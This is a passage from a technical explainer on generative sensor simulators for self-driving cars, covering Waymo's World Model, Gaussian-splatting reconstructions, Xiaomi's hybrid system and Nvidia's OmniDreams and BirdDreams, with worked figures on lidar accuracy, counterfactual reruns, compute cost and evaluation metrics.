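There is no real elephant to compare with the simulated one, so it's not obvious what would count as an error in its distance. If the cameras and the lidar agree on a 6-metre elephant at 40 metres, the driving software faces an unrealistically large animal, which is fairly harmless. It's worse if the camera image fits a normal elephant at 20 metres but the lidar puts it at 40. Real sensors would rarely disagree like that, so the software's reaction would be weak evidence of how it would treat a real elephant. Training on many such scenes might even make the software rely on the wrong sensor.

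Engineers can catch some errors without a real scan:

- They can project the lidar points into the camera image and check that the elephant's points fall inside its outline. This catches a misplaced animal but is weak on distance. If the lidar and the camera are 30 centimetres apart, moving a point from 20 to 40 metres shifts it by less than half a degree in the picture.
- They can measure the elephant in the point cloud. A grown elephant is roughly 3 metres tall, and its feet should be on the road.
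- They can follow it over time. If the car approaches a standing elephant at 10 metres a second, the distance should fall by 1 metre with every turn of the lidar, and the elephant should stay the same size.
- They can run an object detector trained on real lidar data. Wang and colleagues did this for vehicles and found comparable results on real and generated data, though they illustrate this with pictures and give no score.

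A generated elephant could pass all of these checks and still have the wrong intensity, or a surface much smoother than real skin. A more direct test of the transfer would use an animal that Waymo's cars have scanned, such as a horse. Engineers could remove every horse from the post-training data, have the finished model generate lidar from camera footage of horses, and compare the result with real scans. The model would then have seen horses in video but never in lidar, as is the case with elephants. If the generated scans closely matched the real ones, that would be good evidence for the elephant too. Engineers could also scan a real elephant at a safari park, and a person in a T. rex costume in an empty car park.

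Waymo may have done some of this internally, but it has published no results.

### The other demonstrations

The link between appearance and lidar has to stretch further in some of Waymo's clips than in others.

The model probably extrapolates least from Waymo's lidar data when it simulates dangerous events, because Waymo's cars have scanned enormous numbers of cars and trucks. In the clip of a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, only the truck's position is unusual. The same is mostly true of the clip of a reckless driver leaving the road. Movement is the hard part of these events. In one clip, the vehicle ahead drives into tree branches. The branches should bend and spring back, and they let part of a laser pulse through to whatever is behind them.

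The animals and odd objects require more transfer. The elephant is fairly easy because it is large. A Texas longhorn's horns are harder, because at 20 metres the columns of the range image are nearly 5 centimetres apart and a horn is only a cell or two thick. The giant tumbleweed is mostly air, so some pulses should return from its near side, some from deep inside and some from the road behind it. If the model made the tumbleweed solid, it would look like a boulder in the lidar data, and a car might reasonably brake or swerve harder than it would for a real tumbleweed.

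Lidar provides its own light, so a scene should have nearly the same point cloud at noon and at midnight. Waymo demonstrates one scene at six times of day, so comparing the point clouds would be another easy check. Snow does change lidar data, because it covers lane markings that lidar would otherwise detect by their brightness, and falling flakes add stray points to the point cloud. In the clip of the Golden Gate Bridge, the snow is light, and the front camera shows the Waymo car's shadow.

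The flooded cul-de-sac is probably the hardest scene to simulate in lidar. Still water reflects most of a laser pulse that hits it at an angle away from the car, so a correct range image would have few returns from the water but would show the floating furniture clearly. It might also contain a false upside-down house, from pulses that bounced off the water onto a wall. A model trained mostly on dry streets could easily fill in a flat, solid surface instead, making the flood look like a road. That would be a serious error, since real floods caused trouble for Waymo's cars in 2026.

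The correct lidar output may not show the tornado at all, because *Sensor2Sensor* cuts off distances at 150 metres and a funnel cloud a kilometre away would be well beyond that. The clip would then test only how the driving software responds to camera images.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

The announcement doesn't describe the model's architecture, and other developers' designs vary too much to infer it from them. *LandV* (2026) reviews several published systems that generate video and lidar together. Some compress both into a common form and generate them with one network. Others first build a 3D map of which parts of the space are occupied, then derive the camera and lidar data from it. *LandV* itself uses two connected networks of different design. Baidu has also published a design for its Apollo World. In the elephant example, a model that builds the 3D scene first would fix the animal's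 distance before producing the camera and lidar data, whereas a single network would have to learn to keep the picture and the distances consistent.

Waymo hasn't published the model's size, the amount or origin of its post-training data, or whether that data included any large animals. It hasn't said which generation of its sensors the model simulates, or whether the lidar output includes intensity and second returns. It also hasn't published error measurements for either sensor, examples of failures, or the number of attempts it took to generate a convincing elephant. No outside group has reported testing the model.

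Waymo's later publications add little. Its August 2026 article on AI lessons only links back to the February announcement. Paul Tsui, who heads the company's machine-learning platform, outlines the main model behind the Waymo Driver in *ML at Waymo* (2026), slides for a talk at the MLSys conference, but he does not outline the simulator.

### Radar

The announcement doesn't mention radar. Waymo may simulate it by some other method or not at all, and the company's other publications don't make clear which. Tsui's slides and Waymo's December 2025 article both list radar among the driving model's inputs, but the simulated scene in the article has only camera and lidar data.

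*SurfelGAN*, a 2020 Waymo paper by Yang, Chai and colleagues, called it essential to accurately simulate sensors "such as cameras, lidar or radar", and presented a method that worked from camera and lidar recordings.

Engineers could calculate rough radar readings from the positions and speeds of the objects in a scene, if the simulator tracks them. They could also run the driving software without radar. That might make little difference for the elephant on a clear day, since the cameras and lidar both have a good view of it, but it would matter more in heavy snow or thick smoke. Testing without radar could make the software look worse than it is, and training without it could leave the software less able to use radar in the conditions where radar helps most.

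## Altering a recorded drive to ask what would have happened

The first clip in Waymo's announcement starts from a real event, unlike the elephant scene, which was generated from a sentence. A Waymo car's cameras and lidar recorded a vehicle driving towards it in the wrong direction. Partway through the clip, camera and lidar images generated by the World Model replace the recording, and the Waymo Driver evades the oncoming vehicle. Engineers can change something in the event and run it again, which is called counterfactual simulation.

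Waymo's caption is only two sentences long, but the order of events is fairly clear from how closed-loop simulation works:

1. At first, all the sensor data come from the recording. The simulated car is where the real car was, so the recorded view is the right one. The Driver may already be making decisions, but they haven't moved the car off its recorded path.
2. The simulator switches to the World Model, which presumably takes the last recorded frames as its starting point and generates the next camera and lidar images.
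3. From then on, the Driver decides how to steer and brake, the simulator moves the car, and the World Model generates what the sensors would record from the new position. The road and the oncoming vehicle should still look like the real ones, but every image of them is now artificial.

The simulator has to switch because the recorded images are only right for the path the real car took.

Waymo doesn't say what the real car did, when the switch comes, which version of the software was driving, or what controlled the wrong-way vehicle after the switch. That vehicle may have kept to its recorded path, followed a path an engineer drew, or responded to the Waymo car. Each case tests a different what-if question, but the clip could look the same in all three.

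### The three controls

Driving action control sets how the simulated Waymo car moves. The steering and speed can come from the Driver or from a route an engineer has chosen. Waymo gives the example of asking whether the Driver could safely have driven "more confidently instead of yielding". Suppose a Waymo car met a van in a street narrowed by parked cars and stopped to let it through. Nothing went wrong, but a car that always gives way is slow and holds up traffic behind it. An engineer could rerun the encounter with the Waymo car continuing at 10 miles an hour and see whether the two vehicles pass each other or meet at the narrowest point.

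Scene layout control covers road shape, traffic signal states and the behaviour of other road users. With the wrong-way event, an engineer could ask whether the Driver would still have escaped if a cyclist had been in the space it swerved into, or if the vehicle had come into view a second later. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 miles an hour, they approach each other at about 27 metres a second, so the delay would leave the Driver about 27 metres less room.

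Language control changes the time of day or the weather, or creates a whole scene from a description. The weather options in the demonstration are cloudy, foggy, rainy, snowy and sunny. An engineer could use this to ask whether the Driver would have noticed the wrong-way vehicle just as early in fog.

The simulation Waymo showed in December 2025 used a similar division, with text setting the weather and time of day for the whole scene and structured data setting the road users and traffic lights. This makes sense because exact positions, such as a cyclist 1.2 metres from the kerb, are awkward to specify in text.

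Weather affects how cars move as well as how the scene looks. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road stops from 30 miles an hour in about 13 metres. On packed snow it might manage only 2 metres per second squared and need 45 metres. Generating snowy images doesn't lengthen the stopping distance, so the part of the simulator that moves the car must also account for the snow. The other drivers should also be going more slowly. Waymo hasn't said whether asking for snow changes the car's braking or the other drivers' speed.

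A request can also change more of the scene than intended. If asking for fog removes a parked car, the engineer can't tell whether the fog or the missing car changed the outcome.

### Gaussian splatting on a new route

Before the World Model, engineers could already rerun a recorded drive by reconstructing the street with Gaussian splatting. Waymo says this method has "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original.

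As *SymDrive* (2025) explains, each of the soft-edged blobs in the copy, called a Gaussian, has a position, a size, a rotation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing angle. To colour a pixel, the computer goes through the blobs along that line of sight from front to back:

pixel colour = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). If the first blob is red with an opacity of 0.7 and the second is grey with an opacity of 0.9, the pixel is 70% red and 27% grey, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 3%. To fit the blobs to a street, an algorithm draws the scene from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference.

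The algorithm therefore corrects only the errors that are visible from the recorded route. Suppose the back of a parked truck was 20 metres ahead, but the algorithm has placed it at 25 metres and made it a quarter larger. It looks exactly right from the original position. The rest of the drive should expose some of the error, but images recorded while driving almost straight at an object contain little information about its depth. If the simulated car then moves 3 metres to the left, the real truck would shift by 150 pixels in the picture, using the camera from the earlier elephant example (f = 1,000 pixels), but the misplaced one shifts by only 120. Different blobs have different errors, so a surface that looked solid from the original lane can smear or break up. There may be no blobs at all for the far side of the truck if no camera ever saw it.

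Han, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, measured how much image quality falls when a reconstruction is viewed from outside the recorded path. They used places that cars had driven through more than once, built reconstructions from some drives, and compared the rendered views with real photographs from other drives. When the test photographs came from a different lane, standard Gaussian splatting's PSNR, a measure of image similarity, fell from 21.36 to 16.37 decibels. On different routes through junctions, it fell from 21.22 to 14.99. Decibels are logarithmic, so the average squared error roughly tripled in the first case and quadrupled in the second. Changes in light between the drives may explain some of the increase.

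Newer methods do better. *EVolSplat4D* (2026), also based on Gaussian splatting, kept lane markings clear after a 3-metre sideways shift that distorted or blurred them in two earlier reconstructions, although the background still degraded at that distance in one version. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which describes a real-time simulator, raises the broader objection that reconstructions are limited by the data originally captured.

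The World Model generates every view, so it has no missing blobs. Waymo demonstrates it on completely new routes and says it stays realistic and consistent on them, but gives no measurements like those of Han and colleagues.

A generator's weakness is that it can fill a gap with something that was never there. If a real stop sign is half hidden behind a tree, a good reconstruction shows it that way, but a generator might move the branches slightly and make the sign easy to read. Behind a parked van, it might put a hedge where the real street has a driveway. A plausible hedge is fine for training, because the software needs to learn about streets in general. But the driveway might matter a lot when an engineer wants to know whether the car could have proceeded on this particular street, since another car could have come out of it. A reconstruction can't show the driveway either if no camera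 saw it, but it leaves a hole in the picture, so the engineer can at least tell that something is missing.

### Xiaomi's combination of the two

The obvious remedy is to use the reconstruction for what the cameras recorded and the generator for everything else. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, described such a system in *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (May 2026).

One half, WorldRec, reconstructs the street as Gaussians. The computer renders this copy from the simulated car's new position, including any holes, and passes the images to the other half, WorldGen, which keeps what they show and generates what is missing. WorldRec can add more images to its copy as the car reaches new areas. WorldGen can therefore refer back to a stored scene, which should also slow the build-up of errors that affects models working only from their own earlier frames.

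Speed was one obstacle to doing this for many drives. The usual method fits the blobs to each scene separately, which takes about four hours for a ten-second clip. WorldRec has learned from many scenes to predict the blobs directly, which takes about ten seconds, or about 1,400 times faster. WorldGen now removes noise in 4 steps instead of 50. It generates a frame in 0.19 seconds for one camera and 0.46 seconds for three, and can produce up to a minute of video. At 30 frames a second, a minute of single-camera video would take nearly six minutes to generate.

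Xiaomi evaluated the two halves with different metrics. WorldRec reached a PSNR of 28.48 on Waymo's public dataset, against 27.41 for the next best method in the comparison. PSNR compares each image with the real one, so it measures fidelity to a particular place. WorldGen scored 64.97 on FVD, where lower is better. FVD measures how closely the statistics of generated videos match those of real ones, so videos of streets that don't exist can still score well.

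Neither number measures how well the combination works. For the joint model, Xiaomi published only pictures, including several long drives and a set of repeated runs from the same starting conditions. The repeated runs matter for counterfactuals because, if the model generates a different street each time, two runs may have different outcomes even when the engineer changes nothing. The street looks stable in Xiaomi's pictures, but a few selected examples can't show how often that holds.

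*SymDrive* connects the same two technologies in the opposite direction. A diffusion model repairs damaged views from new positions, and the algorithm then refits the blobs to the repaired images. The result is again a stored scene, part of which the diffusion model invented.

Xiaomi kept the combination in its next version. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (November 2026) generates seven camera views for up to 45 seconds and can follow routes that nobody recorded. To prepare the generator for flawed reconstructions, the team damaged some of its training pictures by punching holes in the background, thinning out vehicles and distorting depths. The team also ran six versions of its driving software in the simulator and reports that they ranked in the same order as in tests with real cars for two hazards, dangerous lane changes and late braking. This is encouraging, but six is a small number,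 and the experiment doesn't show how much the reconstruction contributed.

Waymo calls its own model "fully learned", which suggests that it doesn't rely on a stored reconstruction.

### Starting from a dashcam

The World Model can also take video from a dashcam or phone and produce the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded in the same place. A dashcam with a 120-degree lens films only a third of the circle around the car, so the model invents most of the surroundings.

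Waymo's claim that this gives the most factual simulations is reasonable in comparison with scenes made from text, because the video shows events that happened, in that order, on a real road. But the lidar distances are inferred, which limits what an engineer can conclude.

Suppose a car with a dashcam is approaching a slower car. The true gap is 20 metres and is closing at 10 metres a second, so the cars will touch in 2 seconds. If the model makes the whole scene 50% larger, the gap becomes 30 metres and the closing speed 15 metres a second, so the cars still touch after 2 seconds. This time can be worked out from the recording alone, by measuring how quickly the car ahead grows in the picture, without knowing any distances.

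The braking needed is different. To avoid the collision, the car must slow down at a rate of at least

closing speed² / (2 × gap),

which is 2.5 metres per second squared in the real scene and 3.75 in the enlarged one. The simulated Driver would face a harder problem than the dashcam driver did. If the model made the scene too small, the problem would be too easy, and a pass would mean less than it seemed to. Many dashcams print the car's speed on the picture, which would be enough to correct the scale. Waymo hasn't said whether it uses such information.

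The video also shows only what followed from the dashcam driver's actions. If the Waymo Driver brakes earlier or changes lanes in the simulation, the footage no longer shows what the other vehicles would have done.

### Longer scenes at lower cost

Some questions require simulating more than a few seconds. Waymo's example is two vehicles negotiating their way through a narrow lane, like the Waymo car and the van. Longer scenes are harder to compute and to keep stable. For example, in tests of Xiaomi's second version with six cameras, its FID (which is like FVD but for single images, and also better when lower) rose from 19.62 for clips of 21 frames to 58.90 for clips of 211 frames.

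Waymo has a more efficient variant of the World Model for these scenes. Its clips show the variant simulating drives around a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane, through a busy neighbourhood, up a steep street with motorcyclists, and past an SUV making a U-turn. The clips play at four times normal speed, which makes slow drift easier to see but small flaws harder to spot. The wrong-way clip also uses an efficient version, which Waymo says runs in real time.

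The company reports a "dramatic reduction in compute" but gives no figures. It doesn't say how long the scenes last, how many chips the variant needs, how much compute the full model needs, or how much quality the variant loses. Xiaomi published both the time saved and the quality lost for one of its design changes, which cut the time to generate a short chunk of seven-camera video from 2.30 to 1.74 seconds and made FID 2.3% worse.

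The efficient variant may be what Waymo calls a student model. In December 2025 the company said it builds large "teacher" simulators, which are too big to run on hundreds of millions of miles, and then trains smaller students to imitate them. Waymo didn't say in its February announcement whether it made the efficient variant this way.

A rough calculation shows why computing efficiency matters. A billion miles at 30 miles an hour is about 33 million hours of driving. Xiaomi's second version uses eight chips to generate seven camera views at what its developers call real-time speed. At that rate, a billion miles would occupy about 30,000 chips for a year, and Waymo cites tens of billions of simulated miles. Most of those miles probably don't use generated camera and lidar data, though Waymo hasn't given the share. The efficient variant likely generates much of the data for the miles that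 do, so its flaws matter more than the full model's. For most of the clips in its announcement, Waymo doesn't say which of the two models it used.

### How the other driver would have reacted

The result of a counterfactual depends partly on the sensor data. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes Baidu's published generator of camera and lidar data, points out that a mismatch between sensors can change what the driving software perceives and then what it decides. Even with perfect sensor data, the result would also depend on what the other people on the road would have done.

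Waymo was simulating altered drives before it had the World Model. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator who could take over. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the intervention. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the paper, 27 happened only in simulation.

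The simulation had two stages. In the first, everyone else moved as they had in the recording, so a car behind might drive into a Waymo car that braked only in the simulation. If two paths overlapped, Waymo ran the second stage, replacing the other driver's recorded movements with those from a model of how people try to avoid collisions.

The second stage could rule out a false crash, but Waymo ran it only when the first stage showed an overlap. The method would therefore miss any crash that another driver's reaction would have caused, such as a swerve into the next lane. A full closed-loop simulation can find those crashes too, if its simulated drivers behave realistically.

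One of the simulated collisions involved a wrong-way driver late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo Driver detected the vehicle, braked fully and stopped in its lane. The other vehicle then hit it at 29 miles an hour, hard enough to set off an airbag. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver, whom they judged to be badly impaired or tired, would not react.

That assumption counted against Waymo, and it largely decided the result. Suppose that the oncoming vehicle was 35 metres from the stopped Waymo car when its driver could first have reacted, and that it could brake at 7 metres per second squared:

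| Other driver's reaction | Result |
|---|---|
| Brakes after 1.5 seconds | Stops about 3.5 metres short |
| Brakes after 2.5 seconds | Hits at about 26 miles an hour |
| Never brakes | Hits at 29 miles an hour |

The Waymo Driver does the same thing in each row, but a one-second change in another driver's reaction time separates a near miss from a serious crash. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that gave a single response to each situation. Engineers could instead run the event with a thousand different reaction times and report the share of runs that end in a crash, but they would still have to choose the mix of drivers. People who drive the wrong way at night are more likely to be drunk, so using ordinary drivers' reaction times would make that share too low.

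The question about yielding is even harder, because the answer depends on whether the van's driver would have let the Waymo car go first. The Waymo car stopped in the recording, so there is no evidence of how that driver would have responded to a more assertive car, and no later measurement can provide it. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving car safety, raised the general problem in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

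Engineers can at least run the simulator with nothing changed and check that it reproduces the recorded event. They can also collect many similar encounters in which a Waymo car did go first, and compare how real and simulated drivers responded. Waymo told Axios that internal benchmarks show its model is the most realistic so far, but it has not published the results.

Schwall and colleagues thought their approach was workable partly because each simulation covered only the few seconds after the operator took over. They considered people's behaviour over longer periods much harder to model, and Waymo's longer scenes now require modelling it. In the narrow lane, each move depends on the one before. The van creeps forward, the Waymo car hesitates, and the van's driver takes the hesitation as an invitation to go. Waymo said in August 2026 that the traffic in its closed-loop simulations reacts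 "naturally", but did not explain what produces the reactions or how it checks them.

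## Nvidia's OmniDreams, a published simulator that runs in real time

Waymo hasn't explained how the parts of its closed loop fit together, but Nvidia has published those details for its own simulator, OmniDreams, down to the timing of each step. Nvidia released OmniDreams in June 2026. It built the simulator by adapting Cosmos, its family of general-purpose video models, to driving, much as Waymo adapted Genie 3. The technical report, *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, covers the design, training and tests, and anyone can download the code and trained model. Nvidia's *FlashDreams* software, which runs the model, needs a graphics processor with at least 80 GB of memory.

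The adaptation used about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. At 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 650,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet covers in little more than a day. Only about 4,900 of those hours had the accurate road maps and tracked positions of vehicles and people that the finished simulator needs. The team also searched its archive for rare weather, construction zones and complicated traffic, and gave those clips extra weight in later training.

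OmniDreams generates only camera images, while Waymo's model and Baidu's Apollo World also generate lidar data. OmniDreams uses Cosmos 2.5. Nvidia has since announced Cosmos 3, whose training data included 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026).

### One turn of the loop

Three programs take part in the loop. Alpamayo 1, an open driving policy that also writes out its reasoning in words, drives the car. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, keeps the record of where the road, the car and everyone else are. OmniDreams generates the pictures. One turn goes like this:

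1. Alpamayo 1 takes the latest camera images and plans a path for the next few seconds.
2. AlpaSim moves the car along that path, moves the other road users, and records the new positions.
3. A small program draws the updated scene as a plain diagram from each camera's viewpoint, with yellow lane lines, purple crosswalks, grey signs and traffic lights, and blue boxes for cars. This diagram is the control image.
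4. OmniDreams generates realistic frames that match the control image. It also uses its own recent frames and a text description of the weather, the light and the time of day.
5. The new frames go to Alpamayo 1, which plans again.

The first turn has no earlier frames, so engineers supply a single image to start from.

The control image avoids some of the problems caused by Genie 3's lack of a stored scene. If a child walks behind a parked van, AlpaSim still has the child's position. It can also calculate how far from a cyclist the car passed. The video model mainly has to supply the appearance of objects whose positions are already fixed.

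OmniDreams generates several frames at a time, which delays the policy's reactions. The single-camera version generates 8 frames per turn and the four-camera version 16. At 30 frames a second, 16 frames cover 0.53 seconds, during which a car going 30 miles an hour travels about 7 metres. OmniDreams needs the control images for all 16 frames before it starts generating, so AlpaSim has to fix the paths of the car and the traffic for that whole period. If a pedestrian steps out just after a turn begins, the policy can't change its plan until the next turn. Nvidia wants later versions to generate one frame at a time.

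### From whole clips to step-by-step generation

Cosmos, like most video generators, normally produces all the frames of a clip together. The engineers had to turn it into a model that generates a few frames, waits for the car to move, and continues.

Inside the network, information passes between frames through a calculation called attention. The network divides each frame into patches and computes three lists of numbers for every patch: a query, a key and a value. It then updates each patch with a weighted average of the values:

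new content of patch i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, where w_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j)

Here q_i is the query of patch i, and k_j and v_j are the key and value of patch j. (The full formula also has a scaling constant.) The weight w_ij is large when the query of patch i matches the key of patch j. A patch of road that is partly hidden in one frame can therefore take its details from a frame where it is visible.

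In the original Cosmos, j runs over every patch in the clip, including those in later frames. Nvidia changed this to causal attention, which sets the weight to zero when patch j belongs to a later step. Frames within the same step can still attend to one another.

This restriction also saves a lot of computing. Since later frames can't affect earlier ones, the keys and values of a finished frame never change, and the system can store them in a KV cache. On each turn it computes queries, keys and values only for the new frames and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. To limit the cache's size, the single-camera version keeps about the last 0.8 seconds, and the four-camera version keeps about the last 1.1 seconds. Both also keep the first frame of the run as a permanent reference.

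A second is a very short memory, even compared with Genie 3's minute. The control image partly compensates, because the child behind the van will still reappear in the right place. But it doesn't specify the colour of the child's coat, so the colour could change after two seconds out of sight. The same can happen to whole streets. The ZYT AI Team (2026) points out in *ZYT-World* that once a place has left such a cache, the model invents its appearance again on the next visit. The team's own driving simulator has a separate memory for places, trained on nearly a million pairs of views of the same location from different routes.

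Adding the restriction to a finished model makes its pictures worse, so Nvidia trained the model further in two stages. In the first, called Diffusion Forcing, every compressed frame in a training clip gets its own amount of noise. The model therefore learns to restore a very noisy frame when the frames before it are nearly clean, as it must in the simulator.

The earlier frames in this stage still come from real video. To slow the build-up of errors, the second stage, Self Forcing, has the model generate a whole run from its own output during training. There is no single correct result to compare the run with, because the same street can plausibly continue in many ways. Nvidia instead uses two additional networks to judge it. The engineers trained one on real video and then froze it, while the other keeps learning from whatever the simulator currently produces. Both receive the generated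 clip with some noise mixed in and estimate the clean version. Training then moves the clip in the direction

estimate of the real-video network − estimate of the generated-video network.

If the simulator tends to smear lane markings, the second network, unlike the first, learns to predict smeared markings. The difference between their estimates then points towards sharper markings. When generated clips have the same statistics as real ones, the two estimates match and the correction disappears.

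The same stage also distils the slow model into a faster one, which removes noise in 2 steps, half as many as Xiaomi's generator.

### Keeping the cameras consistent

The four-camera version generates a wide front view, a telephoto front view, and views to the left and right. It has no rear camera, although Nvidia says the design supports up to seven views.

If every patch used every other patch from all cameras and all stored moments, the amount of computation would rise with the square of the number of cameras and the square of the number of moments. Nvidia instead uses two kinds of attention. One connects each camera's new frame to that camera's earlier frames, which keeps movement smooth. The other connects the four cameras at the same moment, so that a truck leaving the front view enters the side view with the same colour and shape. With eight compressed frames per camera in the window,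 each frame uses 8 from its own camera, including itself, and one from each of the other three, instead of all 32.

AlpaSim's stored scene also helps keep the camera views consistent, because it has one position for the truck and the program uses that position to draw the truck's box in every control image. The views can still differ in details the box doesn't specify, such as the writing on the truck's side. Nvidia shows a four-camera drive in which the views match well, but gives no measurement of how closely they match.

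### What real time costs

On one GB300, a current Nvidia data-centre processor, the single-camera version takes 118 milliseconds to generate 8 frames:

28 ms to encode the control images + 84 ms to remove noise + 6 ms to turn the result into pictures = 118 ms

The simulator produces eight frames in 0.118 seconds, or 68 frames a second. Those frames show 0.27 seconds of driving, so it runs a little over twice as fast as real time. The 0.118 seconds doesn't include the 0.042 seconds needed to update the cache, which the processor does in parallel, or the time Alpamayo 1 needs to plan.

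Simulating four cameras takes much more computation. One GB300 needs 1.29 seconds to generate 16 frames for each camera, or 12 frames a second per camera, which is well short of real time. Sixteen GB300s need 0.151 seconds, or about 105 frames a second per camera. Sixteen times the hardware gives only about 8.5 times the speed because the processors have to exchange data and some of the work doesn't divide evenly.

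A developer running millions of tests would therefore get more simulated driving from each processor by running many slow simulations side by side. Each four-camera simulation would then take about 2.4 processor-hours per hour of driving. At that rate, simulating a billion miles at 30 miles an hour would occupy about 9,000 GB300s for a year. The similar estimate for Xiaomi's simulator was 30,000 chips, but that was for seven cameras and different hardware. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, generating video takes much more computing than drawing views of a reconstruction.

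Because OmniDreams runs in real time, a person can also drive in it, either to record an expert's response to a hazard or to look for faults in the simulator. Nvidia says OmniDreams differs from earlier driving generators, including Waymo's, because those target "offline rollout" rather than closed-loop use. The difference from Waymo's may be smaller than Nvidia suggests, since Waymo says its wrong-way clip ran in real time with the Waymo Driver in control.

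### Image quality and long runs

Nvidia tested the single-camera model on 1,000 clips it had kept out of training. The team measured FVD, the video score that Xiaomi also used, and ran two existing recognition programs on the generated frames, one to detect vehicles and the other to detect lane lines. It then compared the detections with what should have been in the scene.

| Version of the model | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) |
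|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clips | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
| Step by step, before distillation | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Step by step, after distillation | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| The same, with the fast decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

Vehicle detection fell by more than 40% when the model switched to step-by-step generation, but distillation raised it above its original level. It's unusual for a distilled model to beat the slower one. The team thinks this happened partly because it distilled the model on 58,000 selected high-quality clips. On its project page, Nvidia concludes from the first three rows that "making the model real-time did not cost quality".

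The last row contradicts that. The published speeds depend on a lighter decoder, which turns the compressed frames into pictures in 6 milliseconds. This decoder raises FVD from 24.8 to 45.4, but vehicle and lane detection fall only slightly, so the fast version seems to lose more fine visual detail than information a driving policy needs most.

The vehicle score is 0.400 out of a possible 1. The detector also makes mistakes on real video, and the table has no score for the real clips, so it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from OmniDreams.

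To test longer runs, Nvidia generated 20 seconds of video and scored each five-second part separately. FVD was 95.5 in the first part, then 151.0, 202.5 and 268.4. These figures aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because FVD depends on how the test is set up. An earlier version, which had learned from a model trained on shorter clips, rose from 109.3 to 409.2. The extra training slowed the decline, but quality still fell a long way in 20 seconds. Nvidia says the model keeps "decent quality" for minutes and shows a long example, but it reports scores only for the first 20 seconds.

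If an engineer edits a rare object, such as an elephant, into the starting image, the control image has no box for it, and the model's two inputs conflict. Nvidia found that such conflicts often cause visual faults and inconsistent movement. It trained another version with the boxes of some moving objects removed at random, so that the model learned to continue an object's movement from the images alone. This version produces believable movement in the published examples, though Nvidia doesn't report how often it fails. If the stored scene has no record of the elephant, AlpaSim presumably still can't detect that the car has hit it.

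### Comparing policies in two simulators

Developers mainly want to use a simulator to find out which of two versions of their driving software is better. To test whether OmniDreams can be used this way, Nvidia ran four driving policies through 501 recorded scenes, for 20 seconds per scene. Each policy drove once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from NuRec, Nvidia's simulator based on Gaussian splatting. Both runs used AlpaSim, with the same traffic and starting positions. The team counted collisions and departures from the road, and the four policies ranked in the same order in both simulators.

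The team calls this direct evidence that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world", which is too strong because nobody drove the four policies on a road. The team argues that NuRec can stand in for reality because it reproduces the recorded camera images well near the original route, and the test counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of that route. This is reasonable for the images, but both simulators used the same traffic, so their results would still agree if the other vehicles behaved unrealistically.

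The choice of policies also made the test fairly easy. Three of the four were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, using four, two or one cameras. Removing cameras should make a policy drive worse, and it did in both simulators. A harder test would compare policies of similar quality, since developers usually choose between versions that differ only slightly.

Counting only incidents near the recorded route also leaves out the situations where a generator should have the greatest advantage. For those, Nvidia compared the realism of the images. The team took routes the policies had driven, replayed each in both simulators, and grouped the videos by their average distance from the recorded route. The two simulators had similar FVD close to that route, but farther away NuRec's got worse quickly while OmniDreams' changed much less. As with Xiaomi's generator, though, FVD doesn't test whether the images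 match the recorded street.

Nvidia also combined the two methods, by training a version of OmniDreams to repair damaged NuRec images.

### Traffic that follows a recording

OmniDreams draws the other vehicles wherever their boxes are, so something else has to set the boxes' positions. AlpaSim can use a traffic model for this, but the positions usually come from a recording of a real drive. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Nvidia and the South Korean university KAIST, points out that the other vehicles in a recording can't react to the simulated car.

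Seo and colleagues also trained a version of OmniDreams with the road drawn in the control image but the vehicles left out, so that the video model determined what the vehicles did. It often made mistakes. In one example, a red car seems to switch to the other side of the oncoming traffic. In another, vehicles cross a junction on conflicting paths without reacting to each other. Movement is hard to learn from a driver's view because vehicles hide one another, and a distant fast car can move across the picture at the same rate as a near slow one.

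BirdDreams generates two videos at once, a camera view and a simple map seen from above. Attention connects the two, so the map can guide the vehicles in the camera view, and the camera view can supply things the map leaves out, such as the colour of a traffic light. On the map, a metre is the same number of pixels everywhere, and vehicles rarely overlap. The map covers a square about 69 metres across, centred on the car. If the car and an oncoming vehicle were both doing 30 miles an hour, the vehicle would enter the map only about 1.3 seconds before they met, so for faster traffic the model has to rely more on the camera view.

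The team showed 25 people pairs of videos in which the simulated car departed from its recorded path, and asked which video had more realistic behavior from the surrounding vehicles. Over 375 comparisons, people chose BirdDreams 57% of the time and the OmniDreams version 24%, and rated the rest as ties. They reported physically impossible movement, such as cars that slid or vanished, in the OmniDreams version in 27% of comparisons and in BirdDreams in 9%. The gap was smaller for vehicles that failed to react, at 19% against 11%.

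The viewers judged whether the behaviour looked believable, which is easier to achieve than the right mix of cautious, distracted and aggressive drivers. Seo and colleagues also ran the same situation several times with different random numbers. The simulated car did the same thing each time, but in some cases one run ended in a collision and another did not. A developer could use many such runs to estimate how often a manoeuvre leads to a crash, provided that the model produces each reaction about as often as real drivers do, which Seo and colleagues didn't test.

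### A driving policy made from the simulator

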